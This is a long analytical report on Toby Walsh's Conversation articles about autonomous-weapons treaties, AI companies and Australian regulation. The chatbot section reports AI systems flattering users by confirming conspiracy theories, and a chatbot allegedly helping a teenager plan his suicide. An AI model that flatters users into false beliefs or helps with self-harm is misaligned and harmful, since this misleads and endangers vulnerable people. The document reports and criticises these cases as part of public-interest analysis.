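# Toby Walsh's articles on AI risk, ethics and weapons in The Conversation

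## Walsh, The Conversation and the articles

Toby Walsh is a professor of artificial intelligence at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales) and chief scientist of its AI institute. Since at least 2015 he has written about AI for The Conversation, a not-for-profit news site where academics write for the public with help from professional editors. In his articles there, he argues for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets and for firmer regulation of AI companies. He also doubts most accounts of how AI could exterminate humanity.

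### Walsh's research and public role

Walsh made his scientific reputation in branches of AI older than the one behind ChatGPT. He began in automated reasoning, which involves getting computers to carry out logical proofs, and then moved into constraint programming. In constraint programming, a programmer states the conditions a solution must meet (for example, no nurse works two shifts in a row and every ward has cover), and the software searches for one. This is closely related to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. He also works on computational social choice, the study of how to compute a fair result from people's competing preferences, as in voting or sharing out goods.

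Walsh writes on his university page that Google Scholar ranks him first in the world for social choice, constraints and satisfiability, and in the top 50 for AI as a whole. These rankings are based on citations and compare him only with researchers who chose the same label for their own profiles. His record is still strong, but it is more relevant to what algorithms can do in principle than to how large language models behave. His authority on treaties comes more from a decade of campaigning than from research.

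His recent work is closer to the subjects of his articles. The Australian Research Council funds him through a Laureate Fellowship to explore "trustworthy AI", according to *Toby Walsh*, an author profile on AsiaGlobal Online. Walsh divides that aim into technical problems such as fairness, privacy and robustness. He has also applied AI to matching donated organs with patients. He chaired the expert group that advised the government on AI on behalf of Australia's learned academies, and contributed to the country's ethical framework for AI.

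Walsh's public campaigning began in 2015, when he helped publish an open letter by AI researchers against autonomous weapons. The letter took him to the United Nations and, years later, led Russia to include him on a list of Australians it has banned indefinitely. Two years after the letter, in the VICE interview *Australia's Leading AI Expert Is Worried the Army Is Creating Terminator*, he described himself as something of an accidental activist. By 2026 he was a regular presence in Australian public life. He addressed the National Press Club in February, and in October he appeared before a parliamentary committee whose questioning of AI executives he had just criticised in print, as Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*. Walsh's own log of appearances lists thirteen broadcast interviews on 15 July 2026, one of them about Australia's AI plan.

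### How an article comes about

Andrew Jaspan announced The Conversation in Australia in 2011. Este (2025), now an editor at the British edition, recalls joining other Australian journalists in openly mocking the idea that academics could produce anything to rival their work. The network has since grown to ten editions in 14 countries.

Most articles in The Conversation start with an editor. Its *TCUK academic author guide v1*, written for contributors to the British edition, describes how editors search for academics with the right expertise and commission them directly. In The Open Notebook's *Building Relationships While Editing Experts* (2026), Candice Bailey of The Conversation Africa calls the editor a "thinking partner" who works with the academic to find the focus of the piece.

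The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021) require authors to work for, or have a formal connection with, an accredited university or research body, and generally to be at least doctoral candidates. Except in unusual cases, they may write only on subjects in which they have significant research expertise. A staff journalist edits the text, and the lead author must approve the final version before it appears, including the headline, pictures and captions. Under these rules Walsh must have accepted the headlines on his articles, unlike newspaper columnists, who can often disown theirs.

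Authors must also disclose, alongside the article, any funding or affiliation that is relevant to the subject or that readers could see as relevant. When NZCity, a New Zealand news portal, reprinted Walsh's *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* (2025), it included his declaration. This listed funding from the Australian Research Council, including for a joint project with Surf Life Saving Australia; from a grant programme of the American and Australian science agencies; and from google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for a project with the non-profit Infoxchange. Readers of an article on the AI industry would want to know about the Google grant, though it is hardly evidence that Walsh favours the company, which he has criticised more than once.

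### What the licence does to an article

The Conversation publishes under a Creative Commons Attribution/No derivatives licence, which lets anyone reprint an article free of charge if they credit it and leave it unaltered. Under The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines*, republishers must name the author and the author's institution, credit The Conversation and link back to it. They may adjust the text for time, place and house style, but they need the author's approval for any material edit and for translations, which are legally derivative works. They may run advertisements beside an article but may not sell it separately. Each online copy contains an invisible one-pixel image that tracks where the article appears and how many people open it. toolongdidntread's *Republishing guidelines* (2026), a record of changes to the terms, shows the same licence in force in July 2026.

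Few university websites could match The Conversation's reach. Its *10 ways we are different* reports distribution of more than 22,000 sites and 42 million readers a month. These are the organisation's own figures for the whole network, and they don't show how many people read any one author.

Walsh's *Bard, Bing and Baidu*, about chatbots in search engines, appeared in The Conversation in February 2023. That week, Google announced that it would add a chatbot called Bard to its search engine, and Microsoft responded by promising to put ChatGPT into Bing. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, sent the article to its subscribers. OrissaPOST's *Bard, Bing and Baidu* (2023), in a newspaper from the Indian state of Odisha, reproduces nearly all of Walsh's article and ends with a credit to him and The Conversation. Startup Daily ran the article in Australia, and Stuff ran it in South Africa.

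The Business Standard, an Indian financial daily, also took Walsh's *Bard, Bing and Baidu* (2023) from the agency, but its version is much shorter and omits most of his warnings. Someone who read only that version would have taken Walsh for a commentator on the search market. In the original, he asked whether the race would lead companies to cut corners, noted that Google had held its chatbot back over fears of misuse, wondered whether companies would sell what people tell their chatbots, and pointed to scams and conspiracy theories as likely uses. The Business Standard cut all of this. It kept the heading about cutting corners and his sentence about "a host of risks", but the only risk left after that sentence is that search companies may need new sources of income.

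Cuts on that scale are material edits, which need the author's consent under the guidelines, and the Business Standard copy does not mention any consent. According to a note under the text, everything except the headline and picture came from the agency's feed. But OrissaPOST received an almost full text from the same agency, so it is hard to tell who made the cuts.

UNSW's Business School changed the article less. Its magazine, BusinessThink, shortened the headline of Walsh's *Bard, Bing and Baidu* and changed the timing of Google's announcement from "this week" to "recently", the kind of change the licence permits. A line at the foot credits The Conversation with the first version. Directly below it, though, BusinessThink invites others to republish the article and asks them to state that it "was originally published on Business Think", which would direct readers to the wrong source.

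Republished copies can repeat the original's mistakes. In the original, the chatbot from Baidu, the Chinese search company, "is will be trained" on 50% more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than ChatGPT. The same slip appears in the Business Standard, OrissaPOST, BusinessThink and Stuff. The Conversation undertakes to tell republishers about corrections of substance, but it cannot make them change their copies. OrissaPOST and BusinessThink also left out the disclosure statement, which the guidelines do not list among the things a republisher has to include.

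Other outlets write up an article in their own words, which no licence prevents. In September 2026 Walsh published a list of five ways people imagine AI killing everyone, arranged roughly from least to most probable. An Indian newspaper reported it under the headline *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity? Expert Lays Out Five Most Likely Scenarios* (Free Press Journal, 2026), although "most likely" fits the later scenarios much better than the earlier ones.

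### What the format allows

Walsh's 2023 article on search is under a thousand words long and covers scams and conspiracy theories in two sentences. The 2025 essay, part of a series of longer weekend pieces, has about twice the space. Its first reason for not fearing superintelligence is that intelligence brings wisdom and humility, and it supports this with only one further sentence. An academic paper would have to support so large a claim more fully. However, Walsh can argue at length in his five books, and the articles link to some of the evidence.

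The articles also depend on the news. *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, the September 2026 article that UNSW's Australian Human Rights Institute copied to its site, opens with a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic earlier that month. Walsh's article on a suspected loan fraud at the Commonwealth Bank came out on 27 February 2026, the day he discussed the case on Channel 7's midday news. This approach brings in readers who would not look for an essay on AI policy. It also means that he often writes within days of an event, before anyone has the full facts, and chooses his subjects at least as much from the headlines as from any plan of his own.

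Editing is a real check, but it differs from peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper's methods and reasoning before a journal accepts it. The Conversation does its own fact-checking and does not require an outside specialist to find the argument sound. Its guidelines forbid authors to omit relevant facts to help their case, but allow an article to take one side of a controversy and treat the views in it as the author's own.

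The 2021 guidelines also restrict replies. An academic who disagrees with an article may propose an independent analysis of the same topic, but the editors will not generally consider an article that merely rebuts another one. They were less strict in 2015, when The Conversation published Walsh's reply to each of the philosopher Jai Galliott's four arguments against the open letter on weapons. Such direct exchanges are now less likely on the site, so much of the criticism of Walsh's views has to come from elsewhere.

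### The articles, 2015 to 2026

Walsh also publishes elsewhere. In June 2023, for example, he warned in AsiaGlobal Online that without rules like the European Union's AI Act, the chatbot boom could become a "race of the reckless". The seven articles below, all from The Conversation, show the range of his subjects there.

| Date | Article | Main claim or question |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, soon after 28 July | Reply to Jai Galliott on "killer robots" | An arms race in autonomous weapons would end in disaster, and past UN bans have worked well enough to make another worth having. |
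| February 2023 | *Bard, Bing and Baidu* | Chatbots will replace lists of links and change how people use computers, and the race to build them may tempt companies to cut corners. |
| 17 January 2024 | *Australians are concerned about AI* | Is the federal government doing enough to reduce the risks? |
| 27 May 2024 | *Eat a rock a day, put glue on your pizza* | Google's AI is losing touch with reality. |
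| February 2025 | *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* | Superintelligence is little cause for worry in itself; giving AI control of critical infrastructure or DNA synthesis would be irresponsible. |
| 27 February 2026 | Article on a suspected $1 billion loan fraud at the Commonwealth Bank | The case calls for changes in banking and in business generally. |
| September 2026 | *How would AI actually kill all humans?* | The vaguest extinction scenarios are also the least probable. |

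### Terms

A *lethal autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated by a person, finds, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The press calls such weapons "killer robots". Campaigners want weapons to meet the standard of *meaningful human control*, which means that a person, not the machine, decides whether to use force. Governments and lawyers disagree about exactly what this standard requires. AI and robotics researchers used the phrase in *the 2015 open letter*, published on 28 July that year, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

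A *chatbot* is a program such as ChatGPT that answers in ordinary language, using a model trained to predict text. *Frontier labs* are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models. *Mandatory guardrails* is the Australian government's phrase for legally binding duties on those who develop or deploy high-risk AI, as opposed to voluntary standards.

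*Superintelligence* means AI that is more capable than humans in every domain. In the September 2026 article, Walsh grants that current models are very good at particular problems but denies that this is the same as being better in every domain. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. In February 2023, however, Walsh used the phrase as a subheading for the threat that chatbots posed to Google's advertising revenue.

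## The case for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Walsh has argued against autonomous weapons in much the same terms since he helped organise the 2015 open letter. Walsh (2015) reported in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by mid-August that year, among more than 12,000 signatories from all fields.

### The argument in steps

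The fullest version in The Conversation is Walsh's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and World War III*, which came out in August 2021 as about 50 countries met in Geneva to discuss a treaty. It quotes the letter and builds on his earlier article *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'* (2016). Put in order, the reasoning is:

1. If any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
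2. The weapons need no scarce materials, so they will become cheap and plentiful, and terrorists and rogue states will get them.
3. One programmer will be able to control hundreds of them. Until now, anyone who wanted to do harm on that scale had to persuade, train, feed and pay an army.
4. Whatever the consequences, a machine should not decide whether a person lives or dies.
5. Treaties have limited other terrible weapons, imperfectly but usefully.

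Therefore states should negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The claims about an arms race, cheap weapons and lone programmers are predictions, while the claim about machines deciding who dies is a moral one that would stand even if the arms race never came. The two kinds of claim support different treaties. Someone who fears cheap weapons in the hands of terrorists has little reason to object to one expensive system on a well-run warship, but someone who thinks machines should never choose to kill a person has to object to a robot guarding a border, however careful its owner. The letter's ban on *offensive* weapons doesn't exactly match either concern.

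Walsh presents the open letter as a successor to the secret petition that Manhattan Project scientists sent to President Truman in July 1945, which warned of an era of devastation if rival powers held atomic weapons without control. He also calls autonomous weapons more troubling in some ways than nuclear ones. Few countries have a nuclear bomb because building one takes the resources of a state, skilled physicists and uranium or plutonium, none of which a drone requires.

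That explains why the weapons would spread, but it also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors can track uranium but not hobby drones. Simpson, a former Royal Marines commando who teaches philosophy and public policy at Oxford, made this objection in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* when the letter came out. He thought a ban might hold for high-end systems, which involve few actors with visible factories and tests, but found it "deeply implausible" for technology that people can build in a basement.

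In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, an extract from his 2018 book *2062* published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Walsh answered that chemical weapons are also cheap and easy to make, and states have banned them. In *‘Killer robots’ will be nothing like the movies show* (2022), he made a weaker claim, that regulation won't be perfect but will prevent arms companies from openly selling the weapons. This is believable, and ending open sales would matter, but it would not keep the weapons from terrorists. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explained in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) that open-source AI and a light onboard processor can turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon.

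Walsh wrote in 2018 that the arms race had started, and governments have since confirmed it. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the United States promises to dominate autonomous weapons, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* recounts. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's refusal to let it use the company's products for fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

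The evidence that the weapons will be cheap is good but indirect. Ukraine has shown that an army can modify low-cost drones to kill, as UN Geneva (2025) noted, but a drone with a human pilot is not an autonomous weapon. Activists at the UN talks in November 2026 said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

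The letter's signatories asked whether humanity would start or prevent an arms race. Given all this, supporters of a treaty would now have to persuade governments to give up weapons they have already paid for.

### Galliott's objections and Walsh's replies

Two days after the letter, The Conversation published *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015), which rejected the letter. Galliott had earlier supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but changed his mind. Walsh replied on 14 August.

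Galliott wrote that no robot can really kill without human intervention, because people design it, build it and decide to use it. Walsh called this false and pointed to the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the Korean demilitarised zone. He wrote that in automatic mode the gun will identify and kill a person up to four kilometres away unless that person unambiguously raises their hands.

They were arguing about different things. Galliott had already granted that nobody needs to oversee a lethal machine while it is in use. He argued that programmers, commanders and governments remain responsible for what it does, and a gun that fires by itself doesn't disprove that. But his argument doesn't refute the letter either. Its signatories wanted human control over the weapon in use, and a programmer who finished work months earlier has not decided to shoot anyone in particular.

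Walsh was also too sure of his facts. His link for the SGR-A1 went to GlobalSecurity.org, a military reference site. A spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, had said in 2010 that the robots could automatically carry out surveillance but not fire. Even if the gun has an automatic mode, South Korean soldiers may not leave it on.

Galliott next argued that navies already use such weapons. His example was the close-in weapon system, a gun that detects, assesses and shoots down missiles approaching a ship, with or without a person at the controls. The Australian Navy's version is called Phalanx. Walsh answered that Phalanx is defensive and the letter covered only offensive weapons. He added that it makes no difference whether the weapons already exist. Anti-personnel mines existed before the Ottawa Treaty banned them, and states have since destroyed 46 million. China and the United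 States had developed blinding lasers before the ban on them took effect in 1998.

The reply is right about existing weapons, but its weakest part is the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. The SGR-A1, Walsh's own example of a killer robot, is a fixed gun guarding a border, so the ban he was defending would arguably leave it in place. Mines, one of his main precedents, are also largely defensive. Simpson thought the distinction would not hold in practice, because an army can defend itself against a swarm of drones only with a swarm of its own, and whether the software looks for machines or people is "a matter of detail". Sean Welsh (2015), in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, suspected that the motive for the distinction was political, because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and others had spent billions on defensive systems such as Patriot and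 Phalanx and would never support a ban that included them.

Galliott had offered a better way to draw the line. Nobody objects to Phalanx, he wrote, because navies use it far out at sea against objects approaching at speed, where there is almost no risk of killing a civilian. A test based on what a weapon shoots at and where would allow Phalanx and rule out an SGR-A1 that fired by itself. Walsh later moved towards a similar test. In 2018 he wrote that the first step was to decide that using autonomous weapons to kill people is unacceptable, and in 2022 he called for rules on weapons that use AI to "identify, track and target humans". Simpson's objection still has some force, since the same software might be switched from targeting objects to targeting people, but a rule against targeting people at least fits the moral argument.

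Galliott's third objection was that the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots, which he thought would never exist. He gave no evidence of this fear. Walsh replied that the letter did not discuss sentience, and that "even stupid AI" in killer robots would be a very bad thing. He had in mind swarms of armed quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, made from technology that was nearly available in hardware stores.

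The remark about stupid AI became a regular theme. In 2018 he said he feared giving machines the right to make life-or-death decisions before they were capable enough, and in 2022 he complained that films about sentient robots get the danger wrong. He had been less careful in 2016, when he wrote that the arms race would end in something much like the *Terminator* films. The argument that AI is too stupid for these decisions also weakens as AI improves, but the fear that one person could command an army remains, because more capable weapons would make that person more dangerous.

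Finally, Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" because the "bad guys" ignore them, and cited people who had lost legs to recently laid mines. Walsh replied that bans on biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers had been very successful. He added that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions, even though some states had broken or refused to join those bans.

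### How good are the precedents?

Landmines were a stronger example in 2015 than they are now. In 2022 Walsh could still write that every country in Europe except Russia belonged to the Ottawa Treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving, and Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations. More than 150 states remain, so Galliott's phrase "virtually useless" is still wrong. But the ban failed where it mattered most to its members, next to a hostile country that had never accepted it. Simpson had said in 2015 that a country is justified in renouncing a weapon only if its rivals will also keep to the ban.

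The ban on blinding lasers has worked better, but it is a poor comparison because armies could do without them. Walsh himself calls autonomous weapons "a military dream", because they let a commander take on the riskiest missions without endangering soldiers and expand operations without recruiting more people. In 2018 he explained another advantage, which is that they don't depend on a radio link. The link is the weakest part of a remotely piloted drone, and an enemy can jam it. Governments will not give up advantages like these as easily as they gave up blinding lasers.

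In 2016 Australian officials said that any limits on autonomy would have to be defined and then verified, and warned against underestimating how complex this was. Walsh called the statement unhelpful and wrong. He wrote that almost no banned weapon has a compliance regime. Nobody inspects for blinding lasers or mines, and the biological weapons convention relies on states to report on themselves. He also saw no need for an exact definition, because the laser protocol sets no limit on wavelength or power. He thought states could require meaningful human control and leave its precise meaning to a consensus that would "undoubtably emerge".

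He is right that states can agree on a ban without inspectors, but it is less certain that they will keep to it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons, which he cites in answer to the worry about cheap technology, do have an international inspectorate. Autonomy is harder to check than any of these, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, and an inspector could easily miss the difference. Walsh wrote in 2018 that replacing the soldier who fires a Predator drone's missiles with a computer would be "a small technical step".

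Walsh ended his reply to Galliott by asking where an arms race would lead if nobody banned the weapons. This was a fair complaint, since Galliott had not mentioned the arms race. Walsh was less fair in saying that Galliott simply welcomed the weapons. Galliott did so in his headline, but in his last sentence he asks for "more effective and practical regulation". Walsh also overstated the support for a ban when he listed the US Department of Defense among its backers, even with the qualifier "for the time being". The department's policy required appropriate human judgement over the use of force and did not prohibit autonomous weapons.

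### Could researchers build better weapons instead?

Welsh refused to sign the letter for a different reason. Critics of autonomous weapons say that robots can't tell a fighter from a civilian, can't weigh a military target against the innocent people who would die in the attack, and can't take responsibility. He thought these were serious problems that AI researchers were best placed to work on. He said they should read the Australian Defence Force's manual on the laws of war, find out which duties a machine can carry out, and let governments base policy on experiments. He also didn't accept that military work would tarnish AI, since Alan Turing had worked in signals intelligence at Bletchley Park during the war.

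In 2018 Walsh called the claim that robots could be more ethical than soldiers the "most interesting and challenging" argument for autonomous weapons. He expected researchers to build such robots eventually, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a weapon that would follow the laws of war, and that nobody could stop others from hacking it. The hacking point is not decisive, because an enemy can also hack a drone with a human pilot. Walsh gave a stronger reply in his 2016 article, where he argued that terrorists and rogue nations would not hesitate to remove any safeguards the designers put in. Welsh's programme might make the Australian army's robots behave better, but it would not stop someone else from using the same robots to carry out a massacre.

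The human controller Walsh wants instead may not be much of a safeguard either. In *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at Walsh's university, told Powell that keeping a person in charge of each attack requires a reliable communications link, and that an army with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. He also doubted that the person would make much difference, because operators tend to accept whatever the machine suggests. A treaty could address the first objection by accepting the need for a link. The second is more serious, because a weak definition of human control would allow a person to approve every target in two seconds.

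### Libya, Russia and Australia's defence review

Walsh opened his 2021 article with an apparent case of autonomous weapons in use. According to a UN report, he wrote, Libyan government forces had hunted down rebels in 2020 with Turkish-made quadcopters programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. This describes what the drones could do, but the UN experts did not document a death in which a drone had chosen the target by itself. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to select the target.

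Better evidence came in June 2026, when New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test two years earlier in which operators set fully autonomous drones to destroy anything in a given area. The headline, reproduced in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), implies that the magazine did not count Libya. The account comes from one senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. If it is accurate, the letter's signatories were about right in 2015 when they expected such weapons within "years, not decades". A drone that attacks anything in its area is a good example of what Walsh means by stupid AI.

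In 2022 Walsh wrote about the POM-3, a Russian anti-personnel mine used in Ukraine. A seismic sensor detects footsteps, and a charge throws the warhead about a metre into the air, where it bursts into toothed rings designed to damage vital organs. Russia claimed that AI in the mine could recognise friendly soldiers. Walsh called this absurd, because Russian and Ukrainian footsteps shake the ground in the same way. He cited no tests, but it is hard to see what difference the sensor could detect. He also saw a trend in which governments would claim that a weapon used AI to spare civilians, whether or not it could.

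The POM-3 complicates Walsh's case for a treaty. The Ottawa Treaty already bans such mines, but Russia never joined it and used them.

Walsh had criticised the mine in an interview with The Australian that April, and he is confident that this, rather than the open letter, put him on Russia's list of banned Australians. His evidence is that the only technology journalist on the list was the one who interviewed him. Russia said it imposed the bans in response to Western sanctions and the spreading of false information.

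In 2023 Walsh complained in The Conversation that Australia's Defence Strategic Review mentioned autonomy twice and AI once. He wanted the government to push for international regulation and also to prepare the military for AI in war. A country can want a treaty and still plan for the chance that it won't get one, which was Simpson's position in 2015. Walsh's two demands are compatible if preparation means uncrewed vehicles that people control, or defences against drones, but they conflict if it means building the weapons a treaty would ban. Walsh had ruled that out in 2018, when he wrote that countries need not develop autonomous weapons to deter those who ignore a ban, just as they don't develop chemical weapons for that purpose.

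Walsh still supported a ban in August 2023, when he took part in a podcast that UNSW reported on under the title *AI weaponry should be banned from the battlefield*. Since then his articles for The Conversation have mostly been about chatbots and AI companies, and he has discussed weapons elsewhere. In *Drones, AI weapons ‘third revolution in warfare’*, he told Powell that large swarms of AI drones could overwhelm almost any opponent, and called the crewed F-35 fighter "a very expensive piece of kit".

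The Australian government has since done more to prepare for autonomous weapons than to regulate them. Powell reported that it is spending $1.7 billion on the Ghost Shark, an autonomous underwater drone, and more than $2 billion on the Ghost Bat, a flying one. Both can carry out strikes. Australia takes part in the UN talks but, like Russia and the United States, has opposed a new binding treaty, arguing that existing law is enough.

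### The talks after November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Support for rules is broad nonetheless. Schwarz and Dorsey report that 156 states voted in November 2025 for a UN General Assembly resolution drawing attention to the dangers of autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

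The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, missed it. Seven countries, led by none of the major military powers, had proposed talks on a rulebook: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The text then shrank:

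| Stage | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

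Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, but in his account it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate" at the end. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. The Associated Press confirms that the result was two more years of talks and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

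Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that campaigners judge such results too harshly, and that a "ban or bust" attitude may hide points on which governments already agree. That may be so, but the consensus on human control that Walsh expected in 2016 has not produced a rule in ten years, and Russia can veto one again in 2028.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the convention. The countries behind the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, accepting that the major powers would stay away. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set a standard, stigmatize the weapons and stop companies in member states from selling them. It would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and Walsh's argument begins with the danger that a major military power will push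 ahead with such weapons.

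## Chatbots, AI companies and Australian regulation

In *Bard, Bing and Baidu*, Walsh described a race between companies and explained why one that had been careful with a chatbot might stop being careful.

### Why Google released its chatbot

A search engine earns money when people click on the advertisements around its links. A chatbot answers the question itself, so users have less reason to click. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that advertising on search results brought in about three-quarters of the US$283 billion annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to oversee the company's response. About ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, a model Google had held back for fear of misuse.

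Walsh only asked whether the race would lead companies to cut corners, but his reasoning is clear. The danger of misuse had not gone away in ten weeks, but Google now had much more to lose by waiting. Google may also have made the model safer in that time. Still, its advertisement for Bard that week contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, which suggests Google may not have been checking carefully.

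His figure was too high. Alphabet's accounts for 2022 put search advertising at US$162 billion, or 57% of revenue. The share reaches three-quarters only if YouTube advertisements and those on other companies' sites are included. His argument still holds, because a company will fight hard to protect more than half its revenue.

So far, though, Google has not lost that income. Its search advertising revenue grew to US$198 billion in 2024 and kept growing in 2025, partly because Google put advertisements beside its AI answers. Bing did not overtake Google, as Walsh had thought it might. Other businesses lost the clicks instead. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* reports that by February 2026 Walsh was criticising Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the links, for taking readers away from news websites.

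### The harms he foresaw

Walsh warned in 2023 that chatbots make things up. Google's AI Overviews provided an example in May 2024, when it advised people to eat a small rock every day and to put glue on pizza. The first piece of advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion and the second from a joke on Reddit. In his article that month, Walsh explained that these systems learn what is popular rather than what is true. Hardly anyone writes a serious article about eating rocks, so the system had little to draw on besides The Onion's joke.

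This is a good explanation, but AI Overviews also look up web pages when writing an answer, so part of the problem was the choice of pages. Google could fix that part more easily than the tendency to invent answers, and it soon limited its use of satire and posts by ordinary users.

He also expected criminals to use chatbots to write personalised scam messages. At the National Press Club in February 2026, he cited internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports his claim that 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024, more than US$16 billion, came from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta has called the estimate rough and too inclusive. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how many of the scammers used AI.

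Two days after that speech, Walsh wrote about the suspected loan fraud at the Commonwealth Bank. Loan fraud differs from the scam he described in 2023 because the person deceived is not a member of the public but a lender, which has the staff and money to check documents. The fraud was also still only suspected when he wrote. The case is a fair reason to ask banks to check more carefully, but it is weak evidence of how much AI has added to fraud.

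Walsh asked whether companies would make money from what people tell chatbots. He was right about the source of the money, though not about the exact method. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements people see, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Both companies say they don't sell the conversations themselves.

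In the 2023 article, Walsh also mentioned people flooding social media with conspiracy theories. By 2026 he was more worried about what chatbots tell their users. He told the Press Club that people, or their loved ones, write to him about chatbots that confirm their wild theories. He quoted an email from someone whose chatbot had told them they had "cracked the code". Walsh blamed this on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, and argued that companies would earn less if their products challenged users more.

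In that speech, Walsh spoke at most length about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, and allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death and that the company rushed the model to market without adequate testing. Walsh added that OpenAI policy documents that emerged in the lawsuit recorded decisions to remove safeguards to increase engagement. If the court agrees, this would be much stronger evidence that AI companies cut corners than the timing of Bard, because it would show a company weakening a protection it already had.

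He also cited OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 0.15% of the 800 million weekly users given in the ABC News report *AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for 'Supercharged' Harms* (Burgess, 2026). The estimate doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed or helped, but Walsh is right that it gives OpenAI a reason to strengthen its safeguards.

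Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, shares Walsh's view of the AI race. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), he says that companies face "unbearable" commercial pressure and have not tested a promising technology as rigorously as one would like. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but he reached it three years after Walsh asked the question, when there were far more chatbots to examine.

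### "A little light and a little late"

In mid-2023 the Australian government asked the public how it should regulate AI. In *How should Australia capitalise on AI while reducing its risks?*, Walsh explained the choices. The United States relied on voluntary codes, while Britain used its existing industry regulators. The European Union was about to ban some uses of AI and require safety audits for other risky ones. Australia could strengthen its existing laws, write a new one on the European model, or combine the two.

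Walsh did not choose between these options, but he expected the EU's AI Act to set a precedent, as the EU's data protection law had. By then, 17 countries outside Europe had similar privacy laws. His prediction has proved only partly right. *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026) reports that South Korea's AI law is much less strict than the EU's, that Japan chose voluntary guidance, and that the EU itself has weakened some requirements and postponed deadlines.

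The government released its interim response on 17 January 2024. It said it would work with industry on voluntary safety standards and voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and set up an expert body to help develop options for mandatory guardrails. In The Conversation that day, Walsh called these "all good ideas" but found the response as a whole "a little light and a little late". The EU had started drafting its AI law in 2020. The response identified dangers such as facial recognition leading police to wrongly jail more Indigenous people, but included few concrete steps against them.

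Walsh's most urgent example was elections. More than four billion people could vote in 2024, and he expected AI to transform those elections. Many deepfakes circulated, but Meta reported at the end of the year that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and this one covers only its own platforms. Even so, the 2024 elections were weak evidence for the need to act quickly.

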